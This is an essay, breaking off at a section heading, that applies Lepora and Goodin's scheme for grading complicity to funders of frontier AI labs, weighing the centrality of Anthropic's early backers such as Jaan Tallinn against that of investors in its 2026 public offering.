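# Grading the complicity of AI funders by centrality, proximity, timing and reversibility

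## What does it mean to grade complicity?

Complicity means contributing to a wrong that somebody else commits. For example, a shopkeeper is complicit in a stabbing if he sells the attacker a knife knowing that he plans to stab someone. In everyday use, the word can cover almost any discreditable connection with wrongdoing, and people usually treat complicity as all-or-nothing. Some philosophers treat it as a matter of degree that depends on how much a person contributed, how knowingly, and how bad the wrong was.

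That way of thinking applies to funders of artificial intelligence. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, have grown on money from donors, investment funds and large technology firms. Critics argue that these labs impose serious risks on the public. If the critics are right, the funders have contributed to a wrong, some with the money that started a lab and others with far larger sums once it was big. It isn't obvious which of them contributed more to the wrong.

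Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked for the medical aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin set out a detailed scheme for answering such questions in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The book is mainly about aid workers who must deal with violent people to reach the victims, so it focuses more on reluctant contributors than on willing accomplices. Lepora and Goodin ask, in order, whether an act counts as complicity at all, whether the agent is morally responsible for it, how bad it was, and whether it was nonetheless the right thing to do.

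### Contributors, co-principals and associates

To decide whether an act counts, Lepora and Goodin separate contributors from two other groups. Co-principals are people whose own acts are part of the wrong. In a bank robbery, the gunman, the lookout and the getaway driver are all co-principals, and each answers for the whole robbery, much as each partner in a business is liable for all its debts. Associates are connected with the wrongdoer, but the connection has no causal effect on the wrong. One example, from Lepora and Goodin's précis of the book in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, is pardoning a wrong that is wholly in the past. An associate can become a contributor, though. If burglars commit another burglary because they know a neighbour will never report them, the neighbour's silence has helped to cause it.

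Contributors fall between these groups. They do something that helps, or could help, to cause the wrong, but their act is not part of the wrong itself. On Lepora and Goodin's definition, someone who smuggles a spare rifle to an assassin has contributed to the killing even if the assassin's own rifle works and nobody touches the spare. An online summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, describes contributors as "causally necessary" to the harm, which is a stronger condition than the book requires.

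Giving money is close to a textbook case of contributing. Lepora and Goodin imagine a Boy Scout collecting door to door for his troop's project. A householder who gives him a few dollars contributes to the project without joining the troop or taking part in what it does. Funders of a lab usually contribute in the same way. A funder who also sat on the lab's board and voted for a dangerous release might be doing more than contributing, since the vote could be part of the wrong.

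Lepora and Goodin do not require a contributor to want the wrong to happen, whereas the philosopher Christopher Kutz ties complicity to an intention to take part in a joint action. For Lepora and Goodin, it is enough that the contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental, and that the contributor knows, or is culpable for not knowing, that the act contributes and that what it contributes to is wrong. Lawyers also disagree about whether complicity requires purpose or only knowledge, and the American Law Institute regarded the question as open when it drafted its Model Penal Code. Lepora and Goodin deliberately set a low threshold because crossing it means only that a person has "a case to answer", and the person may have a perfectly good answer.

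### The formula

For people who cross the threshold, Lepora and Goodin make blame depend on four factors, which combine like this:

Blame = (responsibility × badness of the wrong × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

The blame here is pro tanto, Latin for "to that extent". It attaches to the contribution itself, before anyone considers how the contributor might justify it.

The responsibility factor depends on how voluntarily the agent acted, how far she knew that she was contributing, and how far she knew that the principal's act was wrong. If any of the three is entirely missing, responsibility is zero and so is blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint contributes to the robbery but bears no blame for it. Ignorance excuses less readily than force, because Lepora and Goodin count what the agent "could and should have known" as well as what she actually knew. By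 this they mean things that she could have found out and that were worth the time and effort of finding out.

Lepora and Goodin distinguish the badness of a wrong from the blameworthiness of the wrongdoer. They imagine that Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman, and Jim shoots her. Jim does the worse thing, but he acts under duress while Sam acts freely, so Sam is more to blame. A contributor's blame is therefore not a share of the principal's. If a lab's staff had some excuse for what they did, it would not automatically excuse their funders.

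The contribution factor measures how much the act contributes to the wrong. Lepora and Goodin build it from six ingredients:

- Centrality is the share of the ways the wrong could come about, weighted by their probability, in which this contribution is necessary.
- Proximity is how few chance events and choices by other people lie between the contribution and the wrong.
- Irreversibility is the degree to which nobody can undo the contribution's effects, and to which they lock in later steps towards the wrong.
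- Timing, which Lepora and Goodin call temporality, is whether the contribution comes before, during or after the wrong.
- Planning role is whether the contributor helped to make the plan behind the wrong or went along with a plan that others had made.
- Responsiveness is how closely the contributor adjusts to what the others are doing, so as to make the plan work.

Most funders neither draw up a lab's plans nor adjust their conduct from week to week to help carry them out, so they are most likely to differ in centrality, proximity, irreversibility and timing. Combining several factors into one number is a separate, difficult problem.

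Shared purpose is the extent to which the contributor wants what the wrongdoer wants. It comes in degrees and is an added term in the formula, so a contributor with none can still bear a great deal of blame.

One of Lepora and Goodin's cases shows how the parts fit together. A woman secretly drugs her husband so that he will sleep while she sees her lover, and she pays a doctor a huge sum to prescribe the drug. The doctor has no interest in the affair, and Lepora and Goodin remark that he would be delighted if she lost the prescription and had to pay for another. They give no figures for the case, so the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the badness of drugging the husband is 20 on a scale of 100, and the doctor's contribution is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, since the woman has almost no other way to get the drug. He acts freely and knows what is going on, so his responsibility is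 1, and his shared purpose is 0. His blame is then (1 × 20 × 0.9) + (1 × 0) = 18.

If several other doctors would have written the same prescription, the doctor's contribution might drop to 0.3 and his blame from 18 to 6. If he were the lover, with a shared purpose worth 5, his blame would rise from 18 to 23. And if the woman had told him a story about her own insomnia that no reasonable doctor could have seen through, his responsibility would be zero. Both halves of the formula would then be zero, and he would bear no blame for the drugging.

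An investor who puts money into a lab for profit looks much like the paid doctor. The investor shares the lab's aim of succeeding, but that is different from wanting it to endanger people. So the second half of the formula is probably at or near zero for most investors, though probably not for one who presses a lab to skip its safety tests. Two funders of the same lab also contribute to the same wrong, so badness is equal for both, and the comparison between them depends on responsibility and contribution.

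The formula leaves out some things that affect blame. Lepora and Goodin add that a special duty makes a failure worse: many swimmers on a crowded beach may be to blame for letting someone drown, but the lifeguard is more to blame. A foundation that exists to reduce the risks of AI may be more like the lifeguard than an ordinary pension fund is. The formula is best used as an aid to judgement. The bookseller Schweitzer Online advertises it as a "decision heuristic", which seems right.

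### The Rwandan camps

Lepora and Goodin apply the scheme to the 1994 camps for Rwandan refugees, where MSF worked. They had already sorted the actors there in an earlier article, *Grading complicity in Rwandan refugee camps* (2011).

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in and around the Rwandan government organised the massacre of the country's Tutsi minority and of Hutu who opposed them. *Rwandan Refugee Camps in Zaire and Tanzania 1994-1995* (Binet, 2026), a history MSF commissioned of its own conduct, puts the dead at between 800,000 and one million. When a mainly Tutsi rebel army won the war, the Rwandan Armed Forces and many officials who had run the genocide fled abroad, taking hundreds of thousands of Hutu civilians with them by persuasion or threat. Aid agencies set up camps for them in Zaire, Tanzania and Burundi.

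The agencies organized the camps like Rwanda's local government, which left the old leaders in charge. Those leaders drew up the lists of people who should receive food. MSF could see from its vaccination campaigns that the lists greatly exaggerated the numbers, and the leaders kept much of the food. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, employed some local mayors as assistants at $24 a month, including men whom survivors had accused of playing a large part in the killing. Lepora and Goodin report that when security in the camps got worse, UNHCR hired 300 people with powers of arrest and let the camp leaders pick them.

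Lepora and Goodin grade each party's part in using the refugees as a human shield for the men who had carried out the genocide. The army's leaders were co-principals because they devised the abuse and carried it out. Zaire's government was a contributor because it let them cross the border with heavy weapons. The aid agencies were harder to place. One nurse said that she closed her eyes and treated people, and Lepora and Goodin consider whether "connivance", the deliberate overlooking of a wrong, would describe the agencies as a whole. They decide that it is too weak, because the organisations knew, or could and should have known, that supplies would pass through the leaders' hands and strengthen them, and delivered the supplies anyway. The agencies therefore contributed to the wrong, however reluctantly, and for the most part did not even voice disapproval of the abuses.

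Lepora and Goodin assign degrees when they compare one contribution with another. They call the original layout of the camps "definitely essential" to the abuse. Had the organisers kept the militias out, as international law required, the leaders could not have sheltered behind civilians there or used positions of authority to divert aid. The layout was also very hard to undo, because nobody could realistically separate fighters from civilians once both had settled, and UNHCR had given everyone who came in refugee status, with its legal protection. Food and water during that summer's cholera epidemic were at most "potentially essential". They reached even that grade only if the militia diverted them for its war aims and there was at least one plausible course of events in which it could not have pursued those aims without them.

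An agency could also stop delivering, but no one could change the layout. MSF's French section left the camps in Zaire and Tanzania at the end of 1994 and explained its reasons in public. The Belgian, Dutch and Spanish sections stayed. The Belgians tried to reduce the leaders' control over the aid, and the Dutch gathered evidence for lobbying governments. By July 1995 neither effort had changed much, and both sections decided to leave. Stopping ended the contribution from then on but did not recover the food that the leaders had already taken.

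### Judging by what the agent could expect

Lepora and Goodin grade a contribution by what the agent could reasonably have expected at the time, whatever happened afterwards, because morality is supposed to guide action and nobody can be guided by facts that lie in the future. Their example is a back-up assassin, whose job is to fire if the first assassin's gun jams. The first assassin's shot kills, so nothing the back-up did made any difference. They argue that her role was still potentially essential, because when she took it on there was a real chance that the killing would depend on her.

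Suppose two funders give the same amount to two similar labs, on the same evidence. One lab goes on to cause a disaster and the other never harms anyone. The funders get the same grade, because they made the same decision with the same information. A good outcome therefore doesn't prove a funder innocent, and critics cannot use a disaster to raise the grade of someone who had no way of foreseeing it.

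It is often difficult to judge what the agent could have known, as the camps show. Nicolas de Torrenté, an MSF administrator who saw the first refugees arrive in Tanzania in the spring of 1994, told Binet that he noticed how organised they were and shook hands with a mayor who turned out to be a notorious killer. He knew about the genocide from reports but did not put the facts together. Jean-Hervé Bradol, MSF's programme manager in France, recalled that a few weeks later his office told the field staff to look around, because the power structure in the camps was going to cause serious trouble. The staff were busy trying to prevent an epidemic and could not really handle that conversation.

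On Lepora and Goodin's test, de Torrenté's ignorance in the first days is probably a fair excuse, or at least a partial one. It gets much weaker once colleagues have delivered the warning. By November 1994, when the aid organisations in Zaire jointly asked the UN Security Council for a police force to separate the killers from the refugees, ignorance was no excuse. Aid workers bore more responsibility for handing out food in the autumn than in the spring, because each delivery was a new decision made with better information. Similarly, when a funder puts more money into a lab years after a first investment, the new payment needs to be judged separately, on what anyone could have found out by then.

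### Blame for an act that was right on balance

Grading a contribution doesn't settle whether the agent should have made it. Lepora and Goodin think that medical and logistical help at the height of the cholera epidemic was justified, although it strengthened the men who ran the camps. Complicity was the best course open to Oskar Schindler, their other leading example according to the review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Schindler, a German industrialist, consorted with Nazis and contributed to the war effort while saving more than a thousand Jews from the Holocaust.

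Lepora and Goodin argue that an act can be right on balance and still deserve some kind of blame, because looking only at the balance throws away information. They compare a choice that does 4 units of good and 2 of harm with a choice that does 1,002 units of good and 1,000 of harm. Both come out 2 ahead, but they say anyone who sees no difference between them has missed something of great moral importance. The difference also matters in practice. If the agent has overestimated the good by a quarter of one per cent, the larger choice makes things worse overall. The smaller choice does so only if the good is less than half of what the agent expected.

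For funders, the distinction mostly concerns the familiar defence that they backed a lab because they expected it to be more careful than the rivals who would otherwise lead the field. If they were right, they may have done the best thing available. On Lepora and Goodin's account, this is a justification that belongs in the final weighing of good against harm, but the money may still have contributed to whatever wrong the lab then committed.

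### The assumed wrong and the forms of money

Complicity can only be graded in relation to a principal wrong, the wrong that the contributor contributes to. For AI funders, the assumed wrong here is that a frontier lab imposes serious risk on people without adequate safeguards. Whether any lab actually does this is a separate question, and if none does, no funder is complicit in it.

Labs receive money in several forms, whose differences affect the grade. A donor gives money without receiving any ownership, while an investor buys shares. A growing company sells its shares in rounds, each at a price that implies a value for the whole company. The seed round comes at the beginning, when the company may have little more than a few founders and a plan. The term "seed funder" can include any donor or investor whose money starts a lab or pays for its first work.

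Later rounds, often named Series A, Series B and so on, follow as the company grows. A follow-on investor is an existing backer who puts in more money in one of these rounds. A late-stage investor buys in for the first time when the lab is already large. Late-stage investors include people who buy in a public offering, when a company first sells its shares to the public on a stock exchange.

Who receives the payment matters as much as when it happens. If an investment fund pays a lab $100 million for new shares, which is a primary purchase, the lab has $100 million more to spend on computer chips and staff. If the fund instead pays an early employee the same sum for shares she already owns, which is a secondary purchase, the lab's bank balance does not change. A public offering can mix the two, because the company may sell new shares while its early backers sell some of theirs. Nearly all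 later trading on the exchange is secondary. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, a secondary buyer may be an associate with no causal effect on the wrong, unless an easy market for the lab's shares helps the lab indirectly.

Funders can also attach conditions to their money. In milestone financing, an investor commits a sum now but pays part of it only when the lab meets stated conditions, for instance $100 million on signing and another $200 million once a product is on sale. The conditions are normally commercial, though in principle one could be a safety test. They give the funder leverage, meaning the ability to change what the lab does, as do a board seat and the lab's need for more money next year. But a milestone agreement also binds the investor, who owes the money once the lab has met the conditions, whereas an investor with no commitment can stay out of the next round.

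## Did the first funders make the labs possible?

Critics of a lab's first funders usually argue that the lab would not exist without them, and the funders usually answer that somebody else would have paid. In Lepora and Goodin's terms, they disagree about the centrality of the funders' money.

### Essential and potentially essential contributions

Lepora and Goodin call a contribution "definitely essential" if every way of committing the wrong requires it. If an assassin can only get a rifle past security with one particular guard's help, that help is definitely essential. An act that is part of the wrong itself is also definitely essential, because there would be no such wrong without it. A contribution is "potentially essential" if only some ways of committing the wrong require it.

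Potentially essential acts often turn out to make no difference, as with the back-up assassin. Lepora and Goodin also describe a firing squad in which four marksmen hit the victim's heart at the same moment, so he would have died even if one of them had held fire. They still call each shot potentially essential, because the other three guns might have jammed.

Centrality puts such cases on a scale. List all N ways in which the wrong might happen, pick out the M ways in which it depends on the contribution, and weight each way by its probability. Then:

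Centrality = total probability of the M ways ÷ total probability of all N ways

A definitely essential contribution scores 1. An act that could never make a difference scores 0, and Lepora and Goodin don't count it as a contribution.

Suppose the first assassin kills the target 95 times out of 100, and the back-up, who never misses, does so the other five times. The back-up is necessary in five of the 100 deaths, so her centrality is 0.05. If she hits only half the time, the target dies in 97.5 cases out of 100 and she is necessary in 2.5 of them, so her centrality is about 0.03. The cases in which the target survives don't count, because centrality is measured only across cases in which the wrong happens.

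Lepora and Goodin say that centrality depends on both a contribution's size and how likely it is to be essential. With money, larger contributions are more likely to be essential. A lab raising $100 million can usually manage without a $1 million cheque, but it may not manage without the investor who supplies most of the total.

### A donor and a seed investor

Suppose a donor gives a new lab its first $1 million, and there is a 30% chance that someone else would have given the money if she had declined. If the lab is equally likely to endanger people whoever pays, then the wrong depended on her in 70 of every 100 cases where the lab does endanger people, so her centrality is 0.7.

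Suppose an investor puts $50 million into a different new lab, which every venture capital fund wants to back. There is a 90% chance that another fund would have taken his place, so his centrality is 0.1. That is a seventh of the donor's, although he put in fifty times as much money.

The lab is probably more dangerous in the cases where other funders were willing, because a lab that many people want to fund is also more likely to succeed. Suppose a lab with only one willing funder has a 10% chance of growing large enough to impose serious risk, and a lab with several has a 20% chance. Out of 100 cases, 13 then end in the wrong, and the donor is necessary in 7 of them (70 × 10% against 30 × 20%), which lowers her centrality to 0.54. The investor is necessary in 1 case out of 19, or about 0.05. So a funder's replaceability lowers the grade slightly more than it first seems.

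These figures assume that replacement money is a perfect substitute, which it may not be. Suppose that in half of the 90 cases where another fund would have stepped in, it would have done so a year later, and the lab would have done all the same things a year behind. The original investor was then necessary for whatever risk people faced in the first year in 10 + 45 = 55 cases, so his centrality is 0.55 for that year and 0.1 for later years. A year could matter a good deal if governments or safety researchers would have used it well. The delay might also have kept the lab from ever starting, because founders without money take other jobs. If that happened to 15 of the 45 delayed labs, his centrality for the whole wrong would rise from 0.1 to 0.25.

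The terms of the funding matter only if they would have changed what the lab did. If the replacement fund had only demanded more shares for the same money, that would have made the founders poorer without making the public safer. If it had insisted on safety tests that would have prevented the wrong in 20 of the 90 cases, the original investor's centrality would rise to 0.3, because the wrong in those 20 cases depended on him investing instead. If it had pressed for faster releases, his centrality would stay at 0.1, although he would have a better justification for investing.

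### Anthropic's first round

Real funders rarely know how likely it is that someone else would have taken their place. Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A round in May 2021, led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety research. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, James McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a non-profit. The company said it would spend the money on computationally intensive research to make large AI systems easier to steer, understand and rely on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the aim was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them, though he expected to concentrate on research at first. The investors therefore knew that the plan included building more powerful AI.

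Anthropic's $124 million round in 2021 was large for its time. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, cites a *Financial Times* headline from that year about the "record cash" the group had raised. According to Financial Express (2026), Anthropic raised more than 500 times as much, $65 billion, in May 2026. But the size of the early round doesn't settle how central it was, because $124 million might have been decisive in 2021 if nobody else was offering it.

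Tallinn defended his investment in an online exchange with critics in 2025. He said critics are wrong to imply, as they usually do, that without him the AI would not have happened or would have come much more slowly. In his view, well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and without him venture capital would probably have funded Anthropic from the start, as it did several other companies founded by former OpenAI staff. He said the founders could have raised as much, perhaps at a better valuation, which would have meant giving up fewer shares for the same money.

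Tallinn's main critic replied that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting without him and Moskovitz, and that people worried about AI risk should have coordinated to prevent another such company from starting. After Tallinn answered, the critic accepted that venture capitalists were interested enough in 2021 that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

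The later rounds are weaker evidence for Tallinn than they might appear. Anthropic raised $580 million in April 2022, less than a year after its first round, when it had around 40 staff. But it named as lead investor Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. No venture capital firm led an announced round until May 2023, when Spark Capital led one of $450 million, after ChatGPT had made investors desperate to own part of an AI lab.

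This is compatible with Tallinn's account, because he also says that the founders didn't want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy, so they may have turned such money down. The other companies he mentions are limited evidence, though, because some of the best known, such as Safe Superintelligence, began in 2024 or later, and he couldn't have relied on them when he invested. Centrality depends on how many funds would have backed Anthropic in the spring of 2021, and the two sides more or less agree on that. A fair guess at the centrality of the lead investor's money might be between 0.1 and 0.3. The others in the round probably score lower, because the lead investor normally sets the price and terms that the rest accept.

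Tallinn's remark that the AI would have come anyway raises a separate question of how broadly to describe the wrong. If the wrong is that some lab endangers the public, then funding any one of several labs is rarely necessary for it. But people are complicit in the wrongs of a particular wrongdoer. Somebody who buys tools for a burglar is complicit in that burglar's break-ins even if ten other burglars in town would have robbed the same houses. So for Tallinn the relevant wrong is any wrong Anthropic does, and the existence of OpenAI and Google's lab doesn't lower his score.

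### "If I don't, someone else will"

Many people distrust the defence that somebody else would have paid, however likely that was. Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", translated into Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), starts with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do the work if he refuses. Glover, a philosopher, observes that the same excuse would cover nearly anything, since someone is always willing to work as a hired killer or as the chief torturer for a brutal police force.

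Lepora and Goodin can explain part of the discomfort. The killer and the torturer commit the wrong, or part of it, rather than contribute to it, so their acts are definitely essential however many others wanted the job. The weapons scientist and a company that sells arms to a violent government are contributors, and for them the excuse that someone else would have done it does lower the grade of complicity.

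Glover doesn't reject the excuse outright either. He thinks acts should be judged by their consequences, and if taking the job really makes no difference to them, it isn't wrong. But he says people overlook some of the consequences. By taking the job, the scientist gives up the chance of doing something useful, and he makes weapons research look more respectable to colleagues who value his opinion. If he refuses on principle, he can campaign against such research without looking like a hypocrite. Working for years against his own convictions may also corrupt him. Glover admits that these effects might not outweigh the reasons to accept for an obscure scientist with a family to feed and no other job, but they could be enormous for someone as famous as the philosopher Bertrand Russell.

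Glover also describes what he calls spirals, in which each person's act makes the next person more likely to do the same. When people sell a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Fundraising seems to work this way too. Investors look at who has already committed, so a respected early backer makes later ones easier to find. In that case, part of the replacement money exists only because of the funder it is supposed to replace, and he can't count that part in his favour. The chance of replacement has to be the chance that others would have paid if he had said no.

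Some people would refuse anyway, on the principle that evil may come into the world, but not through them. Glover names this principle after Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who expressed it in his Nobel lecture. Glover is unconvinced, because someone who keeps himself blameless may leave other people to suffer for it.

The philosopher William MacAskill is more sympathetic to the excuse. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), he imagines a graduate called Sophie who could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone who would save nine, so by taking it she saves only one extra life a week. MacAskill applies the same reasoning to harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she adds to climate change, but so would whoever got the job instead. If she causes no more emissions than that person and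 gives much of her salary to good causes, nobody is worse off and some people are better off.

Tallinn follows much the same policy, which he sums up as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He adds that his giving grows with his wealth, and that the world needs it more if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares should do best.

One difficulty in applying MacAskill's argument to investors is that a displaced investor still has money to invest. If Tallinn takes a place that a venture fund would have filled, the fund may invest in a rival lab instead, so his investment can add to the total spent on AI even if Anthropic's budget is the same either way. The same can happen with jobs, and MacAskill notes that the replacement issue can be considerably more complicated than his examples.

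The other difficulty is that the donations may not happen in time. Tallinn told his critics that his giving was heavily constrained because he couldn't easily sell his shares, and that his policy doesn't work well if AI becomes dangerous very soon. So he may be unable to use the money in the very situation he is saving it for. His giving has still risen. The critic counted grants of $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn replied that about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear on that list. A public offering should make the shares easier to sell, though it would come five years after the investment.

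MacAskill is also answering a different question from Lepora and Goodin. He asks which career an altruistic person has most reason to choose, and says he isn't discussing obligation. He excludes careers such as contract killing, and if someone would do more harm in a job than her replacement, he requires that the harm be an unintended side effect of a much greater good. He uses the example of Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have, to argue that working for an immoral organisation isn't always immoral. That is compatible with Lepora and Goodin's view that Schindler was complicit.

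On their scheme, Tallinn's argument that venture capital would have paid anyway is a reason to lower his centrality, and so his pro tanto blame. His giving the proceeds to AI safety is a reason to think the investment was justified on balance, but it doesn't reduce his contribution. Low centrality doesn't bring the blame to zero either, because it is only one of six ingredients in the contribution factor. I'd therefore be cautious about the general claim that replaceable funders bear little blame. They probably bear less than irreplaceable ones, but how much less depends on what they provided besides money.

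### Backers who bring more than money

Tallinn conceded that being able to point to investors who shared its concern for safety plausibly helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, although he wasn't sure. Another participant in the debate went much further, saying that most of the early staff joined because safety-minded people seemed to endorse the company, and that a very large part of its value rests on that endorsement. If he is right, a venture fund could have supplied the same money but not the early investors' reputation for caring about safety.

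The evidence is mixed. An employee who joined in 2021 wrote that he did so because he considered it an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity, so the company's mission did help attract staff. But he didn't mention the investors, and he strongly disagreed with the critics' overall case. The founders also had reputations of their own. The Series A announcement listed their earlier work, including GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known paper on preventing AI accidents. A young safety researcher might have trusted them regardless of who funded the company.

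Suppose that another investor would have supplied the money in 90 cases out of 100, but that the lab would still have attracted the staff it needed in only 60 of those. The original backers were then necessary in 40 cases, so their centrality is 0.4, compared with 0.1 if only their money is counted. Two investors who put in the same amount can also differ in centrality. Tallinn and Moskovitz were known for funding work on AI risk, while Schmidt was known mainly for running Google, so a researcher worried about that risk had more reason to be reassured by Tallinn's or Moskovitz's backing.

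Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, turned down an invitation to invest in the same round for a similar reason. He has said he didn't want to contribute to the risk of human extinction, or to signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea or that Anthropic's leaders were likely to be careful enough. His view of Amodei came from a private document, "The Big Blob of Compute", in which Amodei set out his thinking about AI. Dai also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest that would bias him in Anthropic's favour.

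Dai believes that Anthropic invited some people from the rationalist and effective altruist communities, which take AI risk seriously, to invest, apparently to gain their implicit endorsement. He considered the kinder explanation that the company wanted investors who would hold it to account. But as he remembers it, people like him would have bought in through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold the shares, and its manager would have cast all the votes. Dai accepts that this is common among technology start-ups, but it gave small investors less influence than Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's foundation, got from its grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat.

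One person told Dai that his money would have been trivial beside the other sources, so he could have invested and said publicly that it wasn't an endorsement. On centrality alone this seems right. The round went ahead without him, as one would expect if his share was easy to replace. But his reasons mostly concerned the effects on others and on himself, which Glover thinks people forget to count. The critic who stressed endorsement replied that companies shut out investors who criticise them, and that anyone with a large stake would lose money by supporting regulation that hurt the lab. Dai's refusal had a limited effect on others at first, because he doesn't seem to have mentioned it in public until 2023. He thought it would be bad manners to discuss views he had read in a private document.

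Endorsement is harder to replace than money because it adds up. There is a similar argument about arms sales. If one country refuses to sell rifles to a dictator, another may sell him the same rifles, but each seller also expresses support for his regime, and the second's support doesn't cancel the first's. Similarly, safety researchers would have learned from a venture fund's investment that Anthropic might make money, but little about whether it was safe.

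Tallinn partly accepted this too. He agreed that investing can look like approval, and said this had made him hesitate at the time and discuss it with two prominent sceptics. But he doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had declined. He also granted that the criticism is fair if one judges policies instead of single acts. He was thinking of functional decision theory, which roughly tells people to choose as if they were also choosing for everyone who reasons the way they do. Dai, whose refusal had prompted the remark, did not accept the compliment. He doubts that human decisions are linked closely enough for the theory to apply, and relies on ordinary ethics and game theory.

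Judging by policies is close to asking "What if everyone did that?", a question Glover is sceptical of because the answer depends on how one describes the act. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his paper, gives the example that "What if everyone lied?" may have a different answer from "What if everyone lied to prevent a murder?" With Anthropic, too, much depends on who "everyone" is. If every investor worried about AI had declined, venture capital could still have filled the gap. If the worried researchers and advisers had also stayed away, Anthropic might have lost much of its early staff, a far bigger loss than $124 million.

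Early funders can also matter by choosing whom to back. Elon Musk, for example, helped found OpenAI as well as giving it money. The funders' choice matters less at Anthropic, where the founders had already worked together at OpenAI and, if Tallinn is right about their doubts over venture capital, had much of the say in who funded them.

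## Does a late investor's money make a difference?

Anthropic's entire first funding round, $124 million, would have bought about one in every 750 of the shares sold in its November 2026 public offering. According to Anthropic (2026), 1.127 billion shares were sold at $83 each, raising $93.5 billion before fees. The company received $91.6 billion of that, and the rest went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Seven of its suppliers bought another $26 billion of new shares at the same price in a private sale.

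A late investor can put in much more money than a seed funder and still supply only a tiny part of what the lab has to spend. The investment's centrality is the share of the ways the wrong could come about in which the investment is necessary. If the investor had refused, somebody else might have bought the shares, or the lab might have done the same dangerous things with slightly less money. The investment is necessary only in cases where neither would have happened.

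### Demand for the shares

Press reports before the sale suggest that any one buyer was easy to replace. Investors had ordered close to seven times the shares available, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Gulf News' *Anthropic IPO orders hit nearly 7 times shares on offer* (2026). An earlier Bloomberg story, published as The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed*, put orders at about six times the shares available. A Reuters report summarised in UA.News' *Anthropic’s $64bn IPO six times oversubscribed* said that orders had grown from twice the available shares on the first day of the sales campaign to six times by the third. All three reports relied on anonymous sources. The people who can see an order book mostly work for the company or for the banks selling its shares, so they have a reason to make demand sound strong.

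Even an accurate count of orders would overstate demand. Investors can usually reduce or cancel their orders until the banks set the price, and they ask for more than they want when they expect to get only part of it. A fund that wants $100 million of shares and expects to get a third of its order will ask for $300 million. Anthropic's investors had good reason to do this, since bankers had told them that existing backers would come first and that some others would get less than they expected. Some investors were also offering part of their allocation to other buyers for a fee. If those buyers had also placed their own orders, the book included the same demand twice.

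Anthropic also sold more shares than the 825 million it first planned. Orders for seven times that number would cover the final 1.127 billion about five times. If investors typically asked for three times what they wanted, real demand was only about 1.7 times supply.

The price is better evidence than the order book, because people paid it. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) notes that the company had aimed for $70 to $78. It sold over a third more shares than planned, at $83. But demand had limits. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, when some investors had expected $2 trillion, and by 1 December it was trading at about $1.4 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026). That suggests few eager buyers were left at $83 once the first ones had their shares. Still, the chance that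 somebody else would have bought an ordinary buyer's shares at roughly the same price was probably above 90%.

### What Anthropic could have done without the money

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in the six years since its founding, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of its prospectus, republished by Mint. On 30 June 2026 it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. That balance also includes money from customers and lenders, so the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's conclusion that the company "has spent very little money" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) is slightly too simple, but investors' money was clearly not running out. One sceptical investor quoted in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* wondered why a company with such reserves was going public.

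The strongest reason to think a late investor's money makes a difference is that Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it has. The first version of its prospectus, in late October, disclosed more than $475 billion of agreements for computing capacity over seven to ten years, most of which the company cannot cancel. Chip leases took the possible total above $750 billion. The German report *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Börsenstart* puts the total in the amended November version at $900.9 billion, with about $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030. Anthropic must pay $70 billion in the next 12 months.

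How central the offering was depends on which of Anthropic's future models is in question. The cash the company held in June would cover the next year's bill almost twice over, even without revenue, which was about $17 billion in the third quarter. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* predicts that Anthropic will run through its cash quickly unless it raises more soon. That could happen if its spending keeps rising, but a model trained in 2027 seems very unlikely to depend on the offering. If such a model endangers people, the centrality of all the new money together is probably close to zero.

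For models trained around 2030, the offering matters much more. The commitments up to then are over three times the cash Anthropic held in June, and the $91.6 billion covers about a fifth of them. Without it, the company might have borrowed or sold shares privately, but it would probably have raised less and might have had to build less. The offering may also help indirectly. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some of its computing suppliers rely on outside lenders to buy chips and build data centres, and those lenders probably worry less if Anthropic has another $91.6 billion in the bank. Reasonable estimates of the whole offering's centrality for these later models could range from 0.2 to 0.7, so I use 0.5 as a working figure.

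### When investors refuse

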